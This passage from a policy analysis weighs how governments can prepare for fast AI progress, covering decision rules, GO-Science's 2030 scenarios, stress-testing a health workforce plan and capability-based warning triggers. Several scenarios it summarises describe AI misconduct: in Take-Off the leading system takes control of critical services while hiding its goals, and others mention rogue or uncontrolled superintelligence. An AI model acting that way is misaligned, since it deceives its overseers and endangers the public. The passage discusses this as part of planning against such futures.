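Light preparation is now cheaper than none at any probability above 0.7 per cent, and heavy preparation is cheaper than light above 21 per cent. The extra £38 billion for heavy preparation still prevents another 30 per cent of the damage, but that 30 per cent is now £180 billion instead of £18 billion.

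The two rules can now lead to different choices. A state that minimises its largest regret chooses heavy preparation, because its largest regret is £40 billion, compared with £142 billion for light preparation. But if fast progress is only 5 per cent likely, light preparation has the lowest expected cost, at £17 billion, compared with £30 billion for no preparation and £46 billion for heavy preparation.

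The answer depends on the size of the worst loss and how much damage each extra measure prevents. A government can therefore agree on light preparation while its advisers still disagree about whether the loss would be £60 billion or £600 billion, but it must narrow that disagreement before settling on heavy preparation.

Minimax regret has another flaw, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out and Savage accepted. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a gamble to the £600 billion case that earns the state £110 billion if progress is slow and costs it £800 billion if progress is fast. That gain becomes the benchmark for the slow future, so the largest regret of heavy preparation rises from £40 billion to £150 billion. The largest regret of light preparation stays at £142 billion, so the state switches to light preparation.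 Whoever draws up the list of options could use this to steer the decision.

### The reasonable worst case

British officials plan for national emergencies using a method that requires less arithmetic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required departments to describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) states that such cases do not predict what is most likely to happen. For a future pandemic, the 2026 register assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and puts the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent.

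To use this method, officials need to judge which futures are plausible and how much damage each would do. In the example, if they judge fast progress plausible, they choose the option that costs least if it happens, which is light preparation when the loss is £60 billion and heavy preparation when it is £600 billion. If they judge fast progress too unlikely to include, they may not prepare at all. A small change in the estimated probability can therefore change the whole plan.

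The register also places each risk in one of five likelihood bands, divided at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. The break-even probabilities in the example, 0.7, 6.7 and 21 per cent, each fall between two of these limits, so officials could place fast progress in the correct band and still not know whether a measure was worth its cost.

The time limits are a more serious problem for AI. The register assesses malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years, and other risks over five. A ministry that needs three years to replace its computers has to start before the attack it fears falls within the two-year window. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Officials must show how AI could worsen particular emergencies, but that is different from preparing the whole government for fast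 progress.

COVID-19 showed that a severe assumption can still be the wrong one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, and assuming a deadlier influenza would not have corrected that.

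Knowing the worst case did not produce quick action either. By early 2020 all four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of people could become infected (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). Yet the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 a "lost month". The former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill told the inquiry that the government had thought too much about how likely the worst case was and too little about what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Covid inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*).

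The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios (*About this module*). The 2026 register still uses reasonable worst cases, although the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

### Looking for a plan that survives many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast, then use a computer to search hundreds to millions of possible futures for those in which the plan does badly. A robust plan has small regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best alternative, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values, even if it isn't the best plan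 in any of those futures.

In the example, analysts would let the loss take any value instead of choosing between £60 billion and £600 billion. If progress is fast, light preparation is the best option for losses between £4 billion and £127 billion. Above that, its regret grows by £30 billion for every extra £100 billion of loss. Analysts would also vary how well the measures work. If light preparation prevented only 5 per cent of a £60 billion loss instead of half, its break-even probability would rise from 6.7 to 67 per cent. Ministers could then discuss whether a very large loss or an ineffective measure is believable, without first agreeing on a probability of fast progress.

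Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic growth and the environment. They found that no fixed strategy was robust, whether staying the course, speeding up slightly or making a crash effort. They therefore recommend adaptive strategies, in which a government takes some action now and decides in advance how it will respond to new information.

An adaptive strategy could be valuable in the £600 billion case. Suppose the state pays for light preparation and spends another £3 billion on designs and contracts, so that it can expand to heavy preparation if evidence of fast progress appears. The £2 billion for light preparation counts towards the £40 billion for heavy. If progress is slow, the state spends £5 billion. If progress is fast and the evidence comes in time, the total cost is £163 billion, £3 billion more than if the state had chosen heavy preparation from the start.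 If the evidence comes too late, the cost is £305 billion. De Zoete and Burnikell warn that clear evidence may come late, which is a serious objection to relying on adaptation. But at a 10 per cent probability of fast progress, the extra £3 billion is still worth paying if there is at least about a 21 per cent chance of seeing the evidence in time.

The method has weaknesses. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that politicians can pretend to be adaptive to postpone hard choices. The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios once used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the agency drew from them. And few plans work in every future, so ministers must still decide which failures to accept. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty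 and the Great Acceleration*, wants analysts to develop plans with the public, which would at least make those decisions visible.

The choice of decision rule may sometimes matter little. When Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities for AI emergencies in a small pilot, most decision rules gave nearly the same ranking. Each judgement was based on at most two ratings, so this is weak evidence.

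### Estimates that are mostly guesses

All four methods use estimates of damage, and nobody has good ones for fast AI progress. Suppose advisers put its probability anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent and the loss anywhere from £60 billion to £600 billion. Light preparation would then prevent between £0.9 billion and £90 billion of expected damage. It costs only £2 billion, so it is worth buying over most of that range. Heavy preparation would prevent a further £0.5 billion to £54 billion of expected damage but cost an extra £38 billion, so it is worth buying only if both the probability and the loss are near the top of their ranges.

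Advocates can exploit the same uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the claim that underpreparing costs more than overpreparing can justify almost any precautionary spending. If the loss in the example were £60 trillion, heavy preparation would be cheaper than light preparation at a probability of only 0.2 per cent. If the loss were a thousand times larger still, a probability of about one in 470,000 would be enough. An advocate who treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss could justify any budget.

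The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in a 2009 story called "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger offers a vast reward tomorrow in return for a wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value.

Officials should demand evidence that a measure against an unlikely disaster would work, since a tiny chance of disaster multiplied by a tiny chance of preventing it is much smaller still. They should also compare the measure with spending the same money on pandemics or nuclear war, where advocates can make the same argument. This is better than ignoring probabilities below some limit, as the risk register does with highly unlikely extremes, because ignored dangers add up. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 39 per cent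 chance that at least one will.

The objection from tiny probabilities is strong against an expensive programme justified by an enormous imagined loss, but weak against light preparation in the £60 billion case, which is justified if the probability is at least 6.7 per cent. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities over the past two years, so a minister would need a good argument to put the chance of fast progress below 6.7 per cent, though rapid gains in capability do not guarantee damage on this scale.

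### Precaution against haste and against delay

People on both sides of the debate can appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports starting measures such as light preparation early, but officials still have to calculate which measures are cost-effective.

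A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. A hospital could not use an AI tool that might misdiagnose patients, but a regulator could not delay the tool either, because the delay might cause deaths that the tool would have prevented. Sarma and colleagues list similar risks from regulating AI too early. The rules might favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct the use of AI for defence, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

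Acting too early may entrench weak measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", according to Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026). Xavier recommends rules that would remain usable whether AI progress slowed, continued or accelerated, but does not test whether such rules work.

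Precaution is most useful as a reason to prefer measures a government can reverse, such as contracts with a break clause and restrictions with an expiry date.

### When preparation changes the probability

So far the example has assumed that preparing does not affect how fast AI develops, but forecasts and plans can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip makers came to use it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A government that announces it is planning for fast AI progress might similarly attract investment in AI or alarm a rival state into spending more.

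This effect could cancel a measure's benefit. In the £60 billion case, with a 10 per cent probability of fast progress, light preparation lowers the expected cost from £6 billion to £5 billion. If preparing raised that probability above 13.3 per cent, the state would do better not to prepare.

A national programme to build the most powerful AI is especially likely to make AI progress faster, because it gives other countries a strong reason to speed up their own work. Nobody can measure this effect precisely, but a government weighing the expected costs of such a programme should assume a higher probability of fast progress than it otherwise would.

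### Why departments can plan on different speeds

Once a department has a range of forecasts, it can calculate how far above the central one to plan. Suppose that each unit of preparation it turns out to lack costs *U*, and each unit it turns out not to need costs *O*. The department should keep adding units while the chance of needing the next one, multiplied by *U*, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by *O*. It should stop at the level that has a probability of

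*U* / (*U* + *O*)

of being enough. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

If a shortage and an excess would do equal harm, the department should plan on the middle of its range. If a shortage would do nine times as much harm as an excess, it should plan for a level that has a 90 per cent chance of being enough. The ratios in this table are invented, but they show why departments need not all plan on the same assumption.

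| Plan | Result of planning too low | Result of planning too high | *U* to *O* | Chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax forecast | Unnecessary tax rises or spending cuts | Unplanned borrowing or sudden cuts | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Power grid | Long waits for a connection | Customers pay for idle lines | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Cyber defence | Stolen data and closed services | Some repairs earlier than necessary | 9 to 1 | 90% |

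The departments are also forecasting different things. A cyber agency is concerned with what attackers' AI can do, and a finance ministry with how employers use AI. A grid planner needs to know how much electricity data centres will use, which could grow slowly despite fast AI progress if chips and software become more efficient. Fast progress could raise tax revenue by increasing growth, or lower it by reducing employment, since Britain raises far more from wages than from company profits. A finance ministry that assumes fast progress therefore still doesn't know whether to raise or lower its revenue forecast.

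Sarma and colleagues also recommend different assumptions for different policies. They would base security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building testing facilities too soon. Governments should keep supporting research and training whatever the forecast, since stopping and restarting is expensive. They can adjust help for displaced workers as job losses appear, but they must build the systems that deliver it in advance, because that takes years.

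If departments choose their own assumptions, a cyber agency that wants a larger budget might be tempted to exaggerate the cost of a shortage, and a department that dislikes change might exaggerate the cost of an excess. Somebody outside the department, such as the finance ministry or a national auditor, should therefore check the ratio of the two costs.

### Planning on fast progress or across a range

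Planning on fast progress means choosing the option that would be best if fast progress were certain. In the £60 billion case, that option is light preparation. A state that weighed both futures would make the same choice at any probability of fast progress above 6.7 per cent. The conservative assumption is a useful shortcut in this case because light preparation is also cheap if progress is slow.

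In the £600 billion case, the shortcut leads to heavy preparation. Compared with light preparation, this lowers the expected cost by £34 billion if fast progress is 40 per cent likely, but raises it by £29 billion if fast progress is only 5 per cent likely. A government considering a measure this expensive has to estimate the probability, at least roughly, or find a way to buy the measure in stages.

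One practical advantage of a single assumption is that officials cannot easily avoid it. A department that can choose among several futures may plan for the one that requires the least work, and Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures. They add that preparing for a harder future often produces tools that are useful in an easier one. Britain's influenza plans are a counterexample, because the next pandemic differed from the expected one in kind as well as severity.

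A government can reduce both problems by planning for a range of rates of AI progress and requiring every department to include at least one fast scenario. A department that decides not to prepare for that scenario should explain why in writing, with its estimates of the scenario's probability, the loss from being unprepared and the cost of preparing, so that others can challenge them.

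## Writing scenarios and testing policies against them

To test its plans against a future of fast AI progress, a department needs a description of that future detailed enough to show what AI can do, who has lost work and which systems have failed. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers scientific advice, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five futures for departments across government to use as a common starting point.

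### How GO-Science built the five futures

GO-Science developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, which made six factors, and rewrote every scenario.

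Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor. A high score isn't always good. A 5 for security means AI is safe and under control, but a 5 for displacement means it mainly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
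| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of them. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

The design's most useful feature is that two pairs of scenarios have equally capable AI but very different outcomes. In Slow Burn, employers give AI little autonomy and it has little effect on the economy. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, so more businesses and more criminals use it. In Augmented Growth, people still review most of what AI does, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, employers use equally capable AI to replace staff, and only half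 of those who lose their jobs find another. In Take-Off, which is unpaired, AI automates AI research, and the leading system gains control of critical services while hiding its own goals.

The scores are rough judgements. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in its narrative but a 2 where it compares the new scenarios with the old ones. The scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what changes.

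### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

GO-Science decided not to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder for a department to dismiss an inconvenient future as unlikely.

The danger is that readers will assign their own probabilities, perhaps by treating the five scenarios as equally likely. In the invented example with a £600 billion loss, heavy preparation was worth its extra cost if fast progress was more than 21 per cent likely. A minister who gave each scenario an equal chance would put Take-Off at 20 per cent and reject heavy preparation. If GO-Science had merged its two slow scenarios, the same minister would put Take-Off at 25 per cent and approve the preparation, so the decision would depend on how many scenarios GO-Science happened to write. Scenarios are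 better for finding how a plan could fail than for deciding how much to spend on preventing the failure.

### Whether the range is wide enough

Even the lowest capability score describes AI that is "substantially more capable" than the models of mid-2026. On the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code, and completes tasks in those fields that would take a person days.

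Models had already done much of this by December 2026. GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and two OpenAI models had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. GO-Science also expected AI on the slow trajectory to remain poor at producing novel insights. That is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026.

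In other kinds of work, AI has not yet reached the level described in the slow trajectory. That trajectory includes AI that performs like a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but the best models of November 2026 did not meet Epoch's standard for its own office work. Slow Burn therefore now describes almost no further progress in software, mathematics and cyberattacks, but some further progress in ordinary office work.

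The dates in the slow scenarios are also hard to defend. In both, progress slows only after 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until then, it would grow about a hundredfold, from one working week to roughly two working years. Even at the older doubling time of about seven months, cited in GO-Science's evidence annex, it would reach eleven weeks. AI would be limited to tasks lasting days in 2030 only if progress slowed almost immediately.

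The middle trajectory has a similar problem, because it is slower than the measured trend in software. Its AI can complete tasks that take a person "a month or longer" by 2030. Starting from tasks that take a working week in late 2026, the measured trend would reach that level after about two more doublings, in the middle of 2027 at the faster rate or early 2028 at the slower one. GO-Science warns that its trajectories do not simply extend METR's measure, which covers structured work better than messy work. That is a fair defence, because the middle trajectory also requires AI to match people at most other cognitive tasks. But departments should not read "progress continues" to mean that the measured trend in software continues.

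AI keeps improving in all five futures. A war over Taiwan could stop that progress, since the island makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to GO-Science. Omitting a scenario in which progress stops matters little to a cyber agency, which has enough to fear from existing models, but it matters more to a department counting on better AI to save money.

Take-Off describes AI capable enough for a scenario at the fast end, but it covers only one arrival date, 2029. A ministry that starts a three-year replacement of its computers in 2027 would be exposed for one year if that AI arrived in 2029, and for two if it arrived in 2028. Officials should therefore test policies against Take-Off with at least one earlier arrival date.

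The scenarios also omit some important combinations. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in every scenario where capability scores 3 or more, so none has very capable AI that organisations are slow to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this combination, and GO-Science accepts that it could happen. The most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, where it is also out of control. If a plan fails in that scenario, officials cannot easily tell whether the cause was the AI's ability or the lack of control over it.

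### How the 2023 scenarios aged

GO-Science quickly wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. GO-Science warned that parts of it might soon become dated, but did not publish it until April 2025.

The slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, was out of date within about two years. In it, an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis, and in 2030 AI still struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. In fact, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. By early 2026, the best models were also completing software tasks that take a person hours.

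In the fastest scenario, a company claims to have built AGI only as 2030 approaches. Its system can work on one task for days or weeks. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted thought this was implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

The clearest sign of changed expectations is the capability score of the scenario once called AI Wild West. The 2023 version scored 3, for AI that had improved moderately and could produce convincing long videos and cloned voices. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores only 1, the bottom of the new scale, although its AI outperforms experts at software engineering, which would have been remarkable for a score of 3 in 2023.

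GO-Science made other changes for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. It raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about job losses, because so many people could lose work only if most firms used AI. It merged two scenarios about uncontrollable AI and lowered the security score from 4 to 1. It had deliberately left out favourable futures in 2023, so it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. The omission may help explain why 32 members of the public who discussed the first set of scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. GO-Science attributed this partly to the way it had written the scenarios.

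Both sets of scenarios set their slow end too low, the first completely and the second in a few fields within six months. The same office produced both using the same method, so this is weaker evidence of a tendency to underestimate progress than two independent errors would be. The uncertainties behind the scenarios have lasted better than the scenarios themselves. GO-Science reviewed its original uncertainties in 2026 and found that they still covered the main questions about AI. A department can therefore keep using the framework for years, but it should check the descriptions of capability against current models each time it does.

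### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care came close to making a conservative assumption when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It treated high AI capability as a baseline instead of an uncertainty, and asked how well the health and care system would deploy AI, govern it and gain from it. It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions.

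The department examined how each future would affect the health and care systems, patients' experience, the workforce and equality. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used their answers to check whether the scenarios were credible. It defined some of GO-Science's factors more practically. For instance, it treated "global cooperation" as partly a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it from abroad.

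When a scenario specifies what AI can do, officials with no special knowledge of AI don't have to debate when it will match a doctor. They can spend the time on problems they understand, such as what happens if hospitals depend on one supplier. Specifying capability also stops them from choosing to plan for the future that requires the least work.

The disadvantage is that the department dropped both scenarios in which AI does little for hospitals. In one of them, Slow Burn, public opposition and worries about legal liability discourage the use of AI in healthcare. The three remaining scenarios all score 4 or 5 for adoption, yet slow adoption is one of the best-documented problems with medical AI. Treating the depth of adoption as uncertain helped, but the department still started from scenarios in which most of the economy adopts AI quickly. High capability is a sensible baseline for testing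 whether hospitals are safe from attack, but the department should put Slow Burn back when it tests whether AI will save them money.

### Taking a workforce plan through all five

GO-Science recommends three exercises, and the most common is stress testing. Officials take an existing policy, ask what would help or obstruct it in each scenario, and look for changes that would work in several scenarios.

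Suppose a health service writes a ten-year workforce plan in 2027. It employs 100,000 clerical staff and expects AI to let it manage without 30,000 of them by 2032. Each post costs £35,000 a year, so this would save £1.05 billion a year, which it has already promised to spend on extra nurses. It also halves the number of doctors it trains to read scans, and buys all its AI from one American company.

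| Scenario | Where the plan fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Hospitals use AI cautiously. If a third of the saving arrives, the service is £700 million a year short, with too few doctors to read scans | Cut posts only after AI has taken over the work |
| Open Frontier | Attacks and rogue AI shut down hospital systems, and too few staff can do the work by hand | Keep staff who can work without AI |
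| Augmented Growth | AI finds more illness, so the service needs more people to treat patients and check its results | Train more clinicians, including doctors who read scans |
| Transformation Economy | Clerical staff lose their jobs when few employers are hiring, tax revenue falls, and the supplier can raise its prices | Retrain clerical staff to work with patients, and find a second supplier |
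| Take-Off | AI outperforms doctors but cannot be trusted, and staff approve advice they do not understand | Keep the ability to run essential services without it |

The nurses are the safest part of the plan, because jobs that require physical work or personal contact are fairly secure until 2030 in all five scenarios. The cut to scan-reading is the weakest part, because the service needs doctors who read scans in every scenario except perhaps Take-Off. Even in Transformation Economy, demand for experienced experts holds up. Following Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have been the same mistake.

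In most of the futures, it would help to restore the training places and to make each clerical cut only after AI has done the work reliably for, say, a year. Waiting to make the cuts would delay the savings in Augmented Growth, where they do arrive. Nurses take about three years to train, so if the service waited for the savings before training them, it would get them three years late. It would do better to start training them now and accept the risk of having to find their wages elsewhere.

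The ability to work without AI is useful in at least three of the futures and takes little to maintain in Slow Burn, where people still do most of the work. It also gives the service some bargaining power over its supplier in Transformation Economy.

Most of the plan remains untested, however, because the scenarios end in 2030 and the plan runs until 2037. GO-Science adds only a few points about the 2030s to each scenario. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, it expects large-scale automation of physical work to look increasingly likely by 2040, which could eventually affect nursing. The service should therefore commit to its later training places in stages.

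Shock testing adds a sudden event to a scenario. GO-Science suggests looking at policies that might fail, trends that might stop and unexpected events. In this case, officials could ask what would happen if the American government stopped the supplier from selling its best model abroad. A hospital that could switch to an older or downloadable model would have a difficult month, while one that had built its appointments, records and scans around a single product might have to close clinics.

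In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to find out what has to happen first. If the service wants enough doctors to read scans in 2037, and specialist training takes five years, the last of them must start training by 2032. The proposed cut is hard to reverse for the same reason. If the service discovered in 2030 that the cut was a mistake, the first replacements would not qualify until 2035.

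### What other countries' scenarios add

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They too gave no probabilities. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in 2025, a level that the models of 2026 have already passed. If progress continues, they project that by mid-2030 AI will complete software tasks lasting 24 days. At METR's latest doubling time, it would do so by early 2028, even if each day means 24 hours of work.

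The OECD set is more useful for its variations, in which AI improves unevenly. In one, AI is excellent at digital work but very limited in the physical world, and in another, it cannot reliably learn after training. A health service could use the first to test how many nurses it needs without assuming that everything else changes too. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but they had little confidence in their predictions and thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

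*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), bases its five scenarios on the pace of progress and the number of organisations that control the best AI, and gives each scenario two endings. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026 because of a shortage of data and money. That did not happen, but one of the endings is still worth testing policies against. In it, a company makes a breakthrough in 2027 after progress seems to have stopped, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use it to attack shops and local governments. A department that had relaxed because of the plateau would be badly placed to respond.

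The Canadian set includes the most extreme scenarios of fast progress. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with a think tank and about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports five scenarios from the workshop, three of which involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one, rival states each control a superintelligence; in another, a single state or company controls the only one; and in the third, nobody controls it.

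Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments start preparing for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years, although they accept that it is reasonable to doubt that either will come so soon. They chose their five scenarios to expose neglected dangers, so the inclusion of superintelligence in three of them is not evidence that it is likely. Those three are useful to diplomats and intelligence agencies because the main response to each is international cooperation, but a health service could learn very little from them about how many people to train.

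### Whether the exercises change decisions

GO-Science describes its first set of scenarios as widely used and in regular demand, but it does not evaluate whether they changed any decisions. When it describes the health department's work, it explains the method but does not name a policy that the department changed.

There is some experimental evidence that scenarios change people's judgement. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked transport experts to assess investments before and after working through scenarios. The experts rated an investment higher after a scenario in which it proved useful, and lower after one in which it did not. After several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible options, which is encouraging for anyone who wants staged plans and break clauses. The results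 also suggest a risk in the health department's selection of scenarios, because officials who work only through futures with highly capable AI may come to overrate investments that depend on it.

Judging an investment in a simulated scenario is much easier than changing a real budget. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic and found that the country was not ready for one. Many of the resulting recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

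GO-Science could find out cheaply whether its scenarios do any better. Each department could write down its plan and budget before an exercise, and GO-Science could compare them with what the department was doing a year later.

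## Monitoring progress and tying action to warning signs

A government that tests its plans against several futures will find that some measures are valuable only if AI progress is fast. It can start some of these now, prepare others so that it can finish them quickly, and leave the rest until there is evidence that it needs them.

### What to start now and what can wait

Governments can often decide whether to act now or wait for a warning sign by comparing how long a measure takes with how much warning they expect. If officials expect a sign to appear a year before the danger, they can wait for it before starting a measure that takes three months, but they must start a three-year measure now or accept that it will be late. Among the measures that could wait, there is little reason to delay those that are cheap and easy to undo, while expensive or permanent ones should wait for evidence.

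Officials can often split a measure into slow preparation and quick action, with most of the disruption coming from the action. Parliament might need two years to pass a law that lets ministers delay the release of a dangerous model, but ministers could then use the power within days. The government can therefore start on the law now, give it an expiry date, and hold the power in reserve.

| Measure | Cost | Can the government undo it? | Lead time | When to act |
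|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair known weaknesses in government computers | High | No reason to | Years | Now |
| Hire people who can test models | Low | Yes | Months | Now |
| Strengthen the power grid | High | No, but others can use the lines | 4 to 8 years | Now |
| Contract for extra security staff, with a break clause | Low until used | Yes | Months to agree, days to use | Prepare and hold |
| Power to delay a model's release | Low to pass, high to use | Yes, if it expires | Years to pass, days to use | Prepare and hold |
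| Disconnect vulnerable public services | High | Yes | Hours | After a trigger |
| Buy large numbers of AI chips | High | Only at a loss | Months | After a trigger |

The government has to decide now on any measure that is slow, expensive and hard to undo, based on its estimate of how likely fast progress is. If it waited for a warning sign, it would act too late.

The right evidence to wait for also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what a model can do in pre-release tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. For displaced workers, they recommend adjusting help as job losses appear. This approach depends on disruption being spread over years, and they admit that it would fail if AI displaced very many people at once.

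### How much notice a trigger gives

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, shows how to calculate the notice. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *H* hours in

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

months. Take a month of work, about 167 hours, as the level at which some danger begins. The best horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since raised it to about a working week, or 40 hours.

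| Doubling time | Months to 167 hours, starting from 12 | Months to 167 hours, starting from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 | 6 |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 14 | 7 |
| 6 months | 23 | 12 |

A measure that takes 24 months would be late in all six cases, even if the government started it immediately. If the government waited to start until AI could complete month-long tasks, the measure would be two years late.

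Officials can also work backwards from the notice they need. To get *T* months, they must set the trigger at *H* / 2^(*T*/*d*). For a measure that needs two years of notice, that is about 10 hours if the horizon doubles every six months, and 40 minutes if it doubles every three. The best models have already passed both, so any trigger based on this indicator would come too late for such a measure. If testers take a month to publish the result, ministers take another to decide, and the measure takes three more to carry out, the government needs five months of notice. The trigger would then be 94 hours on the slower trend and 53 on the faster one. A cautious government would choose 53 hours, which is not far above GPT-6 Astra's current horizon.

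The actual notice could be shorter, because the horizon rises in jumps when companies release new models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it from about 5 hours to about 12. The same proportional jump from 40 hours would reach 96 and pass both triggers at once. The date could also shift by more than four months in either direction if METR's human timings are wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is possible according to one reanalysis.

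Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their slower forecasts once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. On METR's tasks, a two-week horizon is one doubling away, so AI could reach it in spring 2027. However, METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. A government worried about a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, should use a test of that danger instead.

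### Who watches AI for governments

The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, along with priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards. But it is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it relies on companies agreeing to show it unreleased models and cannot stop a release.

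Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

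CAISSI has much less money and stability than the British institute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs both. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

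Control is moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Earlier that month, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Some people think being closer to the president will bring the testers more influence and money, while critics told ABC News that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

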